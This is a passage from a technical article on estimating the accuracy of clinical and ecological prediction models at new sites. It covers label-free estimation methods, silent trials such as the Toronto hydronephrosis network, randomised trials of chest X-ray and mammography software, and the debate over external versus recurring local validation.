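Testing a model on patients from another hospital requires labels for those patients, which are often missing. The outcome may be years away, as with ten-year survival after prostate cancer, or an expert may have to read every scan or visit every forest plot. *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations* describes clinical data outside the test set as often lacking labels and following a different distribution. The inputs are easier to obtain, because a hospital can run a model on last month's X-rays without needing a diagnosis for each one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate accuracy at a new site from labelled data at the old site and unlabelled data at the new one.

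### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Suppose two hospitals have identical X-rays, so a model gives identical outputs at both, but the outputs match every diagnosis at one hospital and none at the other. Any method that uses only images and outputs must return the same estimate for both hospitals, even though the true accuracies are 100% and 0%.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that complete knowledge of the old site and of the inputs at the new one is not enough to determine an arbitrary model's accuracy at the new site. Doing so requires assumptions that also fix P(Y|X), the chance of each outcome given the inputs, at the new site. Knowing P(Y|X) is enough to build the best possible model for that site, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as building that model.

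The choice of assumption can change the answer a great deal. Take a crude model that flags pneumonia in everyone who coughs, and an old site with these 1,000 patients:

| | Cough | No cough |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80 | 20 |
| No pneumonia | 180 | 720 |

Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient coughs. At the original site, 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a cough is present in 80% of them and 20% of everyone else, so the model is right for 80% of patients. At a new site, half the patients cough. If patients with and without a cough are as likely to have pneumonia as before (covariate shift), 31% of the coughing patients have it and 97% of the others don't, so accuracy is 64%. If instead pneumonia is more common but the cough rates among people with and without it are unchanged (label shift), half the patients must have pneumonia, and accuracy is still 80%. Both explanations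 fit the unlabelled data, so those data alone can't show which accuracy is correct.

### Reweighting the old test cases

Under covariate shift, the old test set contains the right kinds of cases in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by multiplying each case's loss by how much more common its inputs are at the new site:

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[w(X)\,L(Y,f(X))\bigr],\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

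Here p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x at the old and new sites. In the cough example, the weight is 0.50/0.26 = 1.92 for patients who cough and 0.50/0.74 = 0.68 for the rest. The 180 false alarms then count as 346 errors and the 20 missed cases as 14, for a total of 360 errors per 1,000, or 64% accuracy.

The estimate becomes unstable when the sites barely overlap. Suppose 1% of an old test set of 1,000 patients are over 80, and at the new site half are. The ten old patients each get a weight of 50, so a single error among them raises the estimated error rate by 5 percentage points. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

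$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In this example it is about 40, so the 1,000 patients are worth roughly as much as 40 from the new site. If the old site had no patients over 80, no weight could make up for them. (The area of applicability marks the same problem on a map.)

Images are harder still, because almost every image is unique and nobody can count how often it occurs at each site. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) calls estimating the ratios of these frequencies intractable for the Camelyon17 tumour-tissue images. One alternative is to weight cases by the model's confidence, which is a single number. This assumes that the model is right equally often at both sites when it is equally confident, and a new scanner can easily break that assumption.

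### Correcting for a different disease rate

Under label shift, the model's sensitivity and specificity carry over, and only the disease rate π is unknown. The share of patients the model flags, *a*, reveals it, because

$$a=\text{sens}\times\pi+(1-\text{spec})(1-\pi)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat\pi=\frac{a-(1-\text{spec})}{\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1}$$

For the cough model, this is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.6 = 50%. The estimated accuracy is then the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by π and 1 − π. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of classes. They tabulate how often the model predicts class *i* for cases of true class *j* at the old site, a table called the confusion matrix C. With μ for the shares of each prediction at the new site, the estimated class frequencies are

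$$\hat q=C^{-1}\hat\mu$$

Their example is a pneumonia model built where 0.1% of patients have the disease. It flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. If it catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 2 in 10,000 healthy patients, the formula gives a January disease rate of 6.2%.

The method works even if the model is biased or badly calibrated, but it needs examples of every class at the old site and a model that can tell the classes apart. The formula divides by 0.8 when sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, but by 0.2 when both are 60%, so a 1-point error in the share of flagged patients then becomes a 5-point error in the estimated disease rate. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a second family of methods, which treat the model's outputs as true probabilities and find the class frequencies that make the new data most likely.

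Label shift is a strong assumption for hospitals, since sensitivity and specificity often change with the patients. False alarms from a new scanner could also raise the share of flagged patients to 5%, and the formula would still give a large rise in prevalence even if prevalence hadn't changed.

### Counting the unconfident predictions

Garg and colleagues proposed a simpler method, average thresholded confidence. A classifier's confidence in a case is the probability it gives to its chosen class. On labelled data from the old site, the developers find the threshold *t* for which the share of cases with confidence below *t* equals the error rate. The estimated error at the new site is the share of cases there that fall below the same threshold:

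$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[c(x_i)<t]=\text{error}_P\,,\qquad \widehat{\text{error}}_Q=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[c(\tilde x_j)<t]$$

where c is the confidence, and the new site has *m* unlabelled cases x̃. Suppose the model errs on 10% of cases at the old site, and 10% of cases there have a confidence below 0.70. The threshold is then 0.70. If 25% of cases at the new site fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

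The estimate is correct if the number of cases below the threshold still equals the number of errors at the new site, even if they are not the same cases. Garg and colleagues prove that the two numbers stay equal in an artificial task with one genuine sign of the outcome and one shortcut, however unreliable the shortcut becomes. If the genuine sign is also weaker at the new site, the method can overestimate accuracy.

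A network that detects pneumothorax by looking for chest drains would have this problem. Suppose that at another hospital its confidence is below 0.70 on only 5% of the X-rays, so its estimated accuracy is 95%. If 30% of the patients have a small, untreated pneumothorax and the network confidently calls all of them healthy because it finds no drain, its real accuracy is at most 70%.

In Garg and colleagues' own experiments, the accuracy estimates were worst when the new data contained kinds of object absent from training, such as new types of animal within a familiar class. In those cases the estimates were off by 7 to 18 points on average, compared with 4 to 10 points when the types were familiar.

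A single threshold also ignores differences between classes. Models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each predicted class in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026). This lowered the average error in estimated accuracy from 4.4 to 3.5 percentage points across three tasks, two with everyday photographs and one with skin lesions from seven outside datasets. They also applied the idea to three related methods and estimated sensitivity, which matters more to a doctor. The sensitivity estimates were still off by 15 points on average, down from 20.

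### Agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, start from Miller and colleagues' finding that accuracies before and after a shift often fall on a line. Fitting that line takes labels from the new site. Baek and colleagues noticed that the share of cases on which two neural networks give the same answer often follows nearly the same line, and computing this share takes no labels:

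$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_Q)\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_P)+b$$

Developers train several networks, compute how often each pair agrees on the old and new data, and fit *a* and *b* to these agreement rates. They then put each network's accuracy at the old site through the same formula to estimate its accuracy at the new one. For example, pairs that agree on 88% of old cases might agree on 79.5% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 92% of old cases might agree on 83.7%. Then *a* is about 0.7 and *b* about 0, as in the earlier example, so a network with 90% accuracy at the old site should again have about 81.5% at the new one. Baek and colleagues also describe a refinement that uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new data. If training many networks takes too much computation, saved versions from a single training run give somewhat less accurate estimates.

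The main attraction is that a developer can check how closely the agreements fit a line before trusting the estimate. In the tests, the accuracies fell on a clear line when the agreements did and scattered when the agreements scattered, so a poor fit is a reason to distrust the estimate. R² for agreement was 0.995 on satellite images from later years, 0.42 on camera-trap photographs from new locations and 0.23 on tumour tissue from a new hospital.

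But the impossibility argument applies here too. If the diagnoses change while the inputs stay the same, agreement doesn't change and the line still looks perfect. Networks that have all learned the same shortcut can also agree on wrong answers. The match between the two lines held only for neural networks, so the method doesn't extend to the random forests that many map-makers use.

### How far off the estimates are

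The obvious alternative is to pick some cases at the new site at random and label them. With a true accuracy of 80%, 100 labels give a 95% margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}}\approx 0.08$$

or about 8 points either way. The estimate will be off by about 3.2 points on average, which is the figure to compare with the average errors that researchers report for label-free methods. The table gives those errors, in percentage points, from Baek and colleagues' tests on many networks. The last column is the number of random labels that would do as well as the best method in the row, assuming a true accuracy of 80%.

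| Test images | Agreement line (refined) | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence | Labels needed to match the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, later years | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | about 600 |
| Tumour tissue, new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 | about 35 |
| Camera traps, new locations | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 | about 50 |

Average confidence uses the model's mean confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. The label-free methods work very well on satellite images, where the linear relationship Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on familiar and new data also holds, but poorly on the tissue images. A pathologist could quickly label 35 randomly chosen patches, though the patches would have to come from different patients.

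An accuracy estimate that is off by 5 points can still reveal a large drop at a hospital with no labels. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a tumour detector that was right on 96.6% of held-out images from its training hospitals but only 78.7% and 67.3% at two others. But the errors reported for such estimates are averages over many networks, and the estimate for the one network a hospital uses may be among the worst.

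More recent evidence on medical images is mixed. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) tests how well 12 label-free scores rank models by accuracy. On tumour tissue from a new hospital, the scores' rank correlations with actual accuracy ranged from 0.05 to 0.77, and a hospital without labels can't check which score is reliable.

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulates the shift, for example by altering images as if another scanner had produced them. For chest X-ray models, the simulated changes in performance correlated with the real ones at r = 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional image alteration. Kendall's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the changes, was 0.49. Changing the scanner affected performance more than changing the patients' demographics, so much of the 0.93 may come from the difference between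 large and small shifts. The approach also requires knowing in advance what will change.

*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* reports that ordinary testing overstated accuracy on outside data by 20% on average across 13 clinical datasets. The paper's method, which estimates how much a model relies on shortcuts in the way the data were acquired, came within 4% of the actual accuracy on average. Because the method uses no data from the new hospital, it can't distinguish a hospital where the model will do well from one where it will fail.

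Choosing between models may be easier than estimating their accuracy. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that hospitals can now choose from many chest X-ray models, whose performance at other institutions varies widely. In the tissue study that called importance weights intractable, the version chosen by ordinary validation classified 53.1% of images at the new hospital correctly. Choosing with pseudo-labels (a model's own predictions, treated as true) gave 73.2% accuracy, the same as choosing with the real labels.

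### A change in the images is not a drop in accuracy

Many monitoring tools only test whether new inputs differ from old ones. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) checked how well such alarms track drops in performance. They applied 30 alterations, such as blur, noise and rotation, to 2,000 chest X-rays and ran two public networks on them. A test on the networks' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a test on their outputs did so in 52%.

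The researchers then changed the internal features without changing any output. The feature test raised an alarm all six times, and the output test never did. The average change in predicted probability was the best guide to how much the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes) worsened, but a feature-based signal was the best guide to losses in AUROC. The alterations were artificial, and neither network reached the minimum AUROC of 0.75 that the researchers had set beforehand, so the exact rates may not apply to real hospitals. An alarm from such a tool is still a good reason to label some cases.

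### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A hospital with 100 labelled X-rays often has 10,000 unlabelled ones, and prediction-powered inference uses both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average of cheap predictions over all the unlabelled cases, then use the labelled cases to measure how wrong that average is and subtract the error. To estimate accuracy, let z be 1 if the model is right on a case and 0 if it is wrong, and let g be a guess at z that needs no label, such as the model's confidence:

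$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g(\tilde x_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(x_i)-z_i\bigr)$$

Suppose the average confidence is 90% on the 10,000 unlabelled X-rays. On the 100 labelled ones it is 91%, but the model gets only 80 right. Confidence is therefore 11 points too high, and the estimated accuracy is 90 − 11 = 79%. The 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{g-z}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{g}}{N}}$$

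where the σ² terms are the variances of g − z and of g. With many unlabelled cases, only the first term matters, and it is small when g tracks the model's real successes and failures closely.

If g predicts z poorly, the margin can be wider than with the 100 labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes how to avoid this by multiplying g by a number λ wherever it appears. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate right on average. Setting λ = 0 gives the plain average of the labels, and a good choice of λ never does worse than that. With the best λ and plenty of unlabelled cases, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between g and z. A correlation of 0.5 narrows the margin from 8 points only to about 7, and a correlation of 0.9 narrows it to 3.4.

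Unlike the label-free methods, this one assumes nothing about how the new site differs from the old. It does require the labelled cases to be drawn at random from the same patients as the unlabelled ones. If doctors label only the patients who had a biopsy, the correction is right for those patients but may be wrong for the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the formula to survey sampling, which is also where the random check points for maps come from.

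Labeling random patients is least efficient for rare diseases. At a disease rate of 2%, 100 random patients include only about two who are sick. A hospital can label a larger share of the flagged patients and weight the results accordingly, as map assessors do for small classes, but the cases the model missed are among the unflagged patients. In the earlier example, also at 2%, only 2 of the 884 unflagged patients were sick, so a hospital would have to label about 440 of them to expect to find one.

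## What does a silent trial show that past data cannot?

Even a freshly labelled random sample of last month's X-rays comes from an archive, and staff may already have converted the files, filled in missing entries and corrected mistakes. A live model gets its data before these changes. A silent trial, also called a shadow trial, tests the model on live data with its output hidden. The design has five steps.

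1. The team freezes the model, its alarm threshold and every step that prepares the data.
2. It connects the model to the data feed that the finished tool would use, so that each prediction relies only on what the hospital knows at that moment.
3. It stores the predictions where the staff treating the patients can't see them.
4. It collects the outcomes as they become known. The people who record them should not see the predictions either.
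5. It compares the results with criteria it wrote down beforehand, such as a sensitivity of at least 90% and no more than 20 alarms a day.

The second step can expose problems with timing. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 9:30. If the database files the result under 8:00, a test on past records will let a model use it at 8:15, before a live model would have it. Such gaps can affect many patients, as the missing first-hour blood counts did in Michigan's test of Epic's second sepsis model.

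### A network that flagged every kidney

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Some infants recover without treatment, while others need surgery. Doctors usually repeat ultrasounds every three to six months for several years, and may add tests that involve radiation and a catheter. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network built at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys would need an operation.

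The original data held 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children, and the network did well on a random 20% of them. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on 523 new scans without showing the doctors its predictions. The threshold, set using earlier data, was meant to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys.

| Version of the network | Test data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
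| Original | Random 20% of the original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side of the kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same, with age set to zero | First silent trial | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Same, with side set to zero | First silent trial | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Age and side added, images re-saved as JPEG | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
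| Same, retrained with the first trial's scans added | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the network flagged every kidney. The confidence interval for its AUROC was 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that it gave nearly every image the same score.

The team first suspected that a change in the patients was responsible. The new children were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% against 36%). Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and normalisation. The original files were JPEGs, which discard some fine detail, and the new ones were PNGs, which lose no detail. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85. The network had presumably learned to rely on some trace of the JPEG format, which every image in the random test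 set shared.

The 0.85 could have been too high, because the team found this repair by experimenting on the first trial's scans. The second silent trial is better evidence because its 711 scans played no part in the repair. Its result is still less precise than 711 scans would suggest, since they came from 202 children, only 28 of whom had an obstructed kidney.

The threshold didn't carry over as well as the ranking did. It was supposed to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, but after the repair it caught 98% and cleared only 32% of the healthy ones. In the second trial, about one alarm in five was correct. The network would be more useful for ruling out obstruction, since over 99% of the kidneys it cleared were unobstructed.

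Kwong and colleagues also found a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup they checked. They reported 100% for girls, with an interval of 100% to 100%, but the second trial included only six obstructed scans from girls. With so few scans, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 61% to 100%.

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, use this case to argue that comparing the two populations before the silent trial could have saved time and resources. But comparing only ages and sides would have pointed to the wrong cause. Comparing the files would have found the right one if anyone had thought to do it, whereas a silent trial doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what has changed.

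### Counting alarms before anyone sees them

A silent run also lets a hospital count how many alarms its staff would have to handle. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, did this at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. Their software can report 124 findings on a chest X-ray, and each site has to choose which findings should move an image to the front of the reporting queue. The team ran the software in shadow mode on 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors in June and July 2024, then compared three choices of priority findings.

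| Findings that trigger priority | Share of X-rays flagged | Flagged per day, all seven trusts | Known cancers flagged | Flagged X-rays that show cancer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 most associated with cancer | 10.8% | 25 | 90.8% | 8.4% |
| 32 chosen by clinicians | 21.6% | 50 | 95.9% | 4.4% |
| All 41 of high priority | 37.9% | 87 | 97.3% | 2.6% |

Only the second and third columns come from the silent run. The known cancers came from 1,282 older X-rays, all of which a radiologist had reported as abnormal, so the table can't show whether the software finds cancers that radiologists miss. For the last column, the team assumed that 1% of the new patients had a detectable cancer. The team didn't follow these patients up, to save effort and because shadow mode runs only briefly. But at a rate of 1%, the 13,802 X-rays would have included about 138 cancers, enough to estimate a sensitivity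 near 90% to within about 5 percentage points. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

### What silent trials leave out

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Nature Health, 2026) screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. These studies overwhelmingly reported measures of accuracy, such as AUROC and predictive values. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was clinically true of patients on site, and those that did varied widely in how thoroughly they checked. The studies gave less attention to how staff would use the tool and whether anyone had consulted patients. They also didn't agree on what to call this kind of test or why to run it.

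A published "silent trial" may mean anything from a few weeks of logged scores to a full rehearsal. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says some trials used measures with no clinical use.

No formal guidelines exist for silent trials, although DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI cover the reporting of later clinical studies. Project CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, intends to write some. It is led by Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the hydronephrosis study. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) want silent trials to test accuracy, fairness among local patients, data security and fit with daily work. In the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*, McCradden calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard"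 and argues that eliminating failures at this stage lets hospitals concentrate on the models that work.

She would like hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting a tool. In February 2026 the guidance was still in development. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), published that July, still describes evidence from this phase as "conceptually unsettled". A requirement would mean little until someone defines what the trial must contain.

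### Accurate software, same waiting time

Even a complete silent trial can't show what clinicians do with the model's output or whether patients benefit. To learn that, researchers have to show staff the output, ideally in a randomised trial.

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, ran the LungIMPACT trial at five English hospital trusts. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, a study of staff experiences during the trial, reports that the software had shown high sensitivity and specificity in earlier tests. The software was available for all patients, and the researchers randomised by day whether it moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. They analysed 93,326 X-rays.

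| Median time from X-ray to | Priority off | Priority on |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the time to the report differed significantly. Saving 13 hours matters little when the median wait for a scan is 53 days, and the researchers think the hospitals lacked the capacity to report at once and arrange the next tests. In an earlier study by some of the same team, a radiographer read the X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan that day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues argue that if LungIMPACT had required the same, it would have measured the effect of reorganising the clinic, which has little to do with the software.

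Moving an X-ray up the queue also doesn't help the patient if the radiologist then reads it as normal. In 53 of the 558 cancers, the software flagged the X-ray but the radiologist reported it as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal.

The trial also measured how often doctors diagnosed lung cancer after an X-ray, which Bramley and colleagues had assumed. The rate was 0.6%. If it held in Manchester, about 2.7% of the X-rays flagged using the findings that clinicians chose would show cancer, rather than 4.4%.

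In Sweden, the MASAI trial gave a better result for software that helps to read mammograms. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the software or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every image. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with the software detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

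The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. The difference, about 82 women against 93, could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show only that the new method was not meaningfully worse, and it did. The evidence that it improved care is the higher sensitivity and the reduced workload. None of these figures measures survival.

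The two programs also did different jobs. In Sweden the software helped decide which women had cancer, whereas the English trial tested only the order in which radiologists read the images. A silent trial of the English software could have confirmed its accuracy and counted its alarms without showing that faster reports would leave the wait for a scan unchanged.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

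Once staff act on a model's alarms, patient outcomes no longer show what would have happened without the alarms. Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients and flags 100, and early treatment prevents half of the emergencies expected among those flagged.

| | Output hidden | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Emergencies among 900 unflagged patients | 20 | 20 |
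| Share of alarms that come true | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |

Twenty patients are better off, but the model seems to have become less accurate, so a hospital that judged it by these figures might switch it off.

A harmful model can seem to improve in the same way. Suppose it flags 100 patients as beyond help, of whom 70 would die even with full treatment. If doctors believe it and withhold treatment, 90 may die. The share of correct predictions would then rise from 70% to 90% because the model led to 20 more deaths. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2023 preprint on this danger, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam and colleagues.

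Showing surgeons the output would be especially likely to bias the evaluation of the kidney network, because Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. A surgeon who saw a high score might be more willing to operate, and the operation would make the prediction correct by definition. Hiding the output prevents this. After launch, a hospital can still get an estimate without this bias if it keeps hiding the output for a random share of patients or days.

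A silent trial doesn't supply missing diagnoses, however. Joshi and colleagues discuss models that detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Only patients who also had an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much, have a confirmed diagnosis. If a model ran silently on everyone with an electrocardiogram, researchers couldn't check many of its alarms without ordering extra scans, which would change the patients' care.

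### Field surveys after the prediction

In ecology and remote sensing, the equivalent of a silent trial is a field survey made after the prediction. The random check points that Wadoux and colleagues recommend fit this design if the surveyors don't know what the map predicts at each point, because a surveyor who expects to find a rare plant may search longer.

Outcomes can be harder to collect in the field than in a hospital. If surveyors find a species on 60% of their visits to places where it lives, a single visit to each site will make a perfect map look wrong at 40% of the occupied sites. Three independent visits reduce that to about 6%. For land cover, the main risk is delay, since a farmer may clear a forest between the satellite image and the survey.

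People can also change the outcome a map predicted. If rangers patrol the places with the highest forecast risk of deforestation and keep loggers out, a later survey will find forest still standing there, and the forecast will look wrong. Leaving a random share of the high-risk places without extra patrols would show how accurate the forecast was and how much forest the patrols saved, though some forest would be lost.

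## Is one external validation enough, or must every site keep validating?

A silent trial covers one hospital for a few months, but patients differ between hospitals, and a hospital's own patients change over the years. To support broader claims, developers usually validate the model on data from one or two other sites, and some journals require this external validation.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no external validation study justifies calling a model validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

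Researchers tested a model that predicts deaths among people in hospital with COVID-19, using 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. On average there were 0.65 deaths for each death the model predicted, but for a new group that ratio could range from 0.23 to 1.89. A single external validation gives only one result, so it can't show this variation, and a developer who needs a good result to publish may not report a bad one.

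An example involving measurements is a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.78 on a random test set, but fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on traits such as age and sex, and to 0.52 when they also matched them on the scanner and the urgency of the order. Clinicians also record data differently. In a study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

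Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, as an example of change over time. At the start of a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, it predicted a death rate of 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. At the end, it predicted 7.6%, and the actual rate was 2.8%. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. Models of kidney injury built on American veterans' records from 2003 drifted in the same way up to 2012.

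These examples show that large variation between sites happens, but not how often, because the researchers chose them to make a point. Nishino and colleagues found little variation within one health system in Japan. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results from tens of varied locations would be reassuring, but would not guarantee good results at the next one. They want more external studies across many sites, and a local check before any hospital starts using a model.

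### Replacing external validation with local checks

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records, run it silently, fine-tune it on the data collected and then keep checking it. Software companies already maintain their models in roughly this way.

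One argument for validating at every site is that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available rather than because they resemble the places where the model will run. Many models also use inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as which tests staff order. On this view, it would be surprising if a model that predicts readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. The argument is weaker for a model that reads tissue slides, because tumours vary less between hospitals than working habits do, although stains and scanners still differ.

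Another premise is that studies of a model's effect on care are so rare that external validation has become the final test in practice. More recent figures support this. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the devices cleared in the United States to a registered prospective trial.

Recurring local validation, as Youssef and colleagues describe it, would not measure a model's usefulness before launch. They say it can measure usefulness because it captures what local staff do with the output, but staff never see the output in either of the tests they propose before launch, one on past records and one in silent mode. *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that technical measures often fail to predict clinical impact, and this applies to local measures as much as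 to external ones.

Many hospitals also have too few cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) studied deaths within 30 days of a heart-valve replacement through a catheter, using a Dutch national registry of 16 centres. By my calculation from the published rates, the five largest centres had between 45 and 81 deaths each over eleven years. None of them could meet the rule even with all eleven years of data, and a yearly check would rest on four to seven deaths.

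Local checks are also a poor way to choose a first product. A hospital comparing ten products would have to get access to all ten and connect them to its records, whereas published external results let it shorten the list first. Without results from elsewhere, it can't tell whether a low score is due to the product or to its own patients.

The evidence that hospitals need local validation came largely from external validation, and combining the two can give a more precise estimate than local data alone. Suppose a hospital tests the COVID-19 model on 300 patients, 30 of whom died, and gets an AUROC of 0.70. On its own, this result is compatible with a true value between about 0.59 and 0.81. If the hospital treats itself as a random draw from the same population as the 24 earlier groups, and weights its own result and theirs by precision, its estimate becomes 0.73 with a range of 0.65 to 0.81.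 Using the external studies removes about the lowest quarter of the original range without any new patients.

### Failing on familiar or on unfamiliar patients

A model's AUROC can fall at a new hospital even if nothing is wrong with the model, because similar patients have similar risks, which are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 heart-disease models whose median AUROC was 0.76 in development and 0.64 on outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the outside figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from case mix.

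Azizmalayeri and colleagues do this patient by patient.

1. They train an autoencoder on patients from the development hospitals. This is a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar records badly, so the reconstruction error measures how unusual a patient is.
2. They find the error that 90% of development patients stay below. Patients at the new hospital with a larger error count as unfamiliar.
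3. They compute the model's accuracy separately for familiar and unfamiliar patients.
4. They also reweight the new hospital's patients to match the development hospitals, which shows whether the model still works on the kind of patients it was built for.

The method is similar to the area of applicability that Meyer and Pebesma proposed for maps. Developers can share the autoencoder instead of the patient records.

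The team fitted a model of 30-day mortality on data from four of the five largest Dutch hospitals and tested it on the fifth, holding out each hospital in turn. In four of the five tests, the model did worse at the held-out hospital than in internal validation. Reweighting reduced or removed the gap for Hospitals 1, 3 and 4 but not for Hospital 5.

At Hospital 4, the error rose sharply only in the most unfamiliar tenth of patients. An ordinary external validation there would suggest the model is poor. The more detailed result suggests that the other four hospitals can keep using it if they flag unusual patients. Flagging isn't enough at Hospital 4, where a substantial share of patients are unfamiliar, so it needs an adapted model.

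The contrast may look larger than it is because the team measured error with the Brier score, which is higher where deaths are more common, even if every predicted probability is right. A perfect model would score about 0.02 in a group where each patient has a 2% risk and about 0.07 where each has an 8% risk. The AUROCs also differed between the two groups, so this is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that similar patients may have a different risk at Hospital 5, because 2.7% of patients died there, compared with 3.4% elsewhere, and reweighting hardly changed the difference. But Hospital 5 had 45 deaths where about 57 would be expected, and that gap could easily be chance.

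### Four repairs and the data they need

When a model's probabilities are wrong at a site, the smallest repair that works is usually the best one, because larger repairs need more local cases. For a model that outputs a probability p, the two simplest repairs have the form

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

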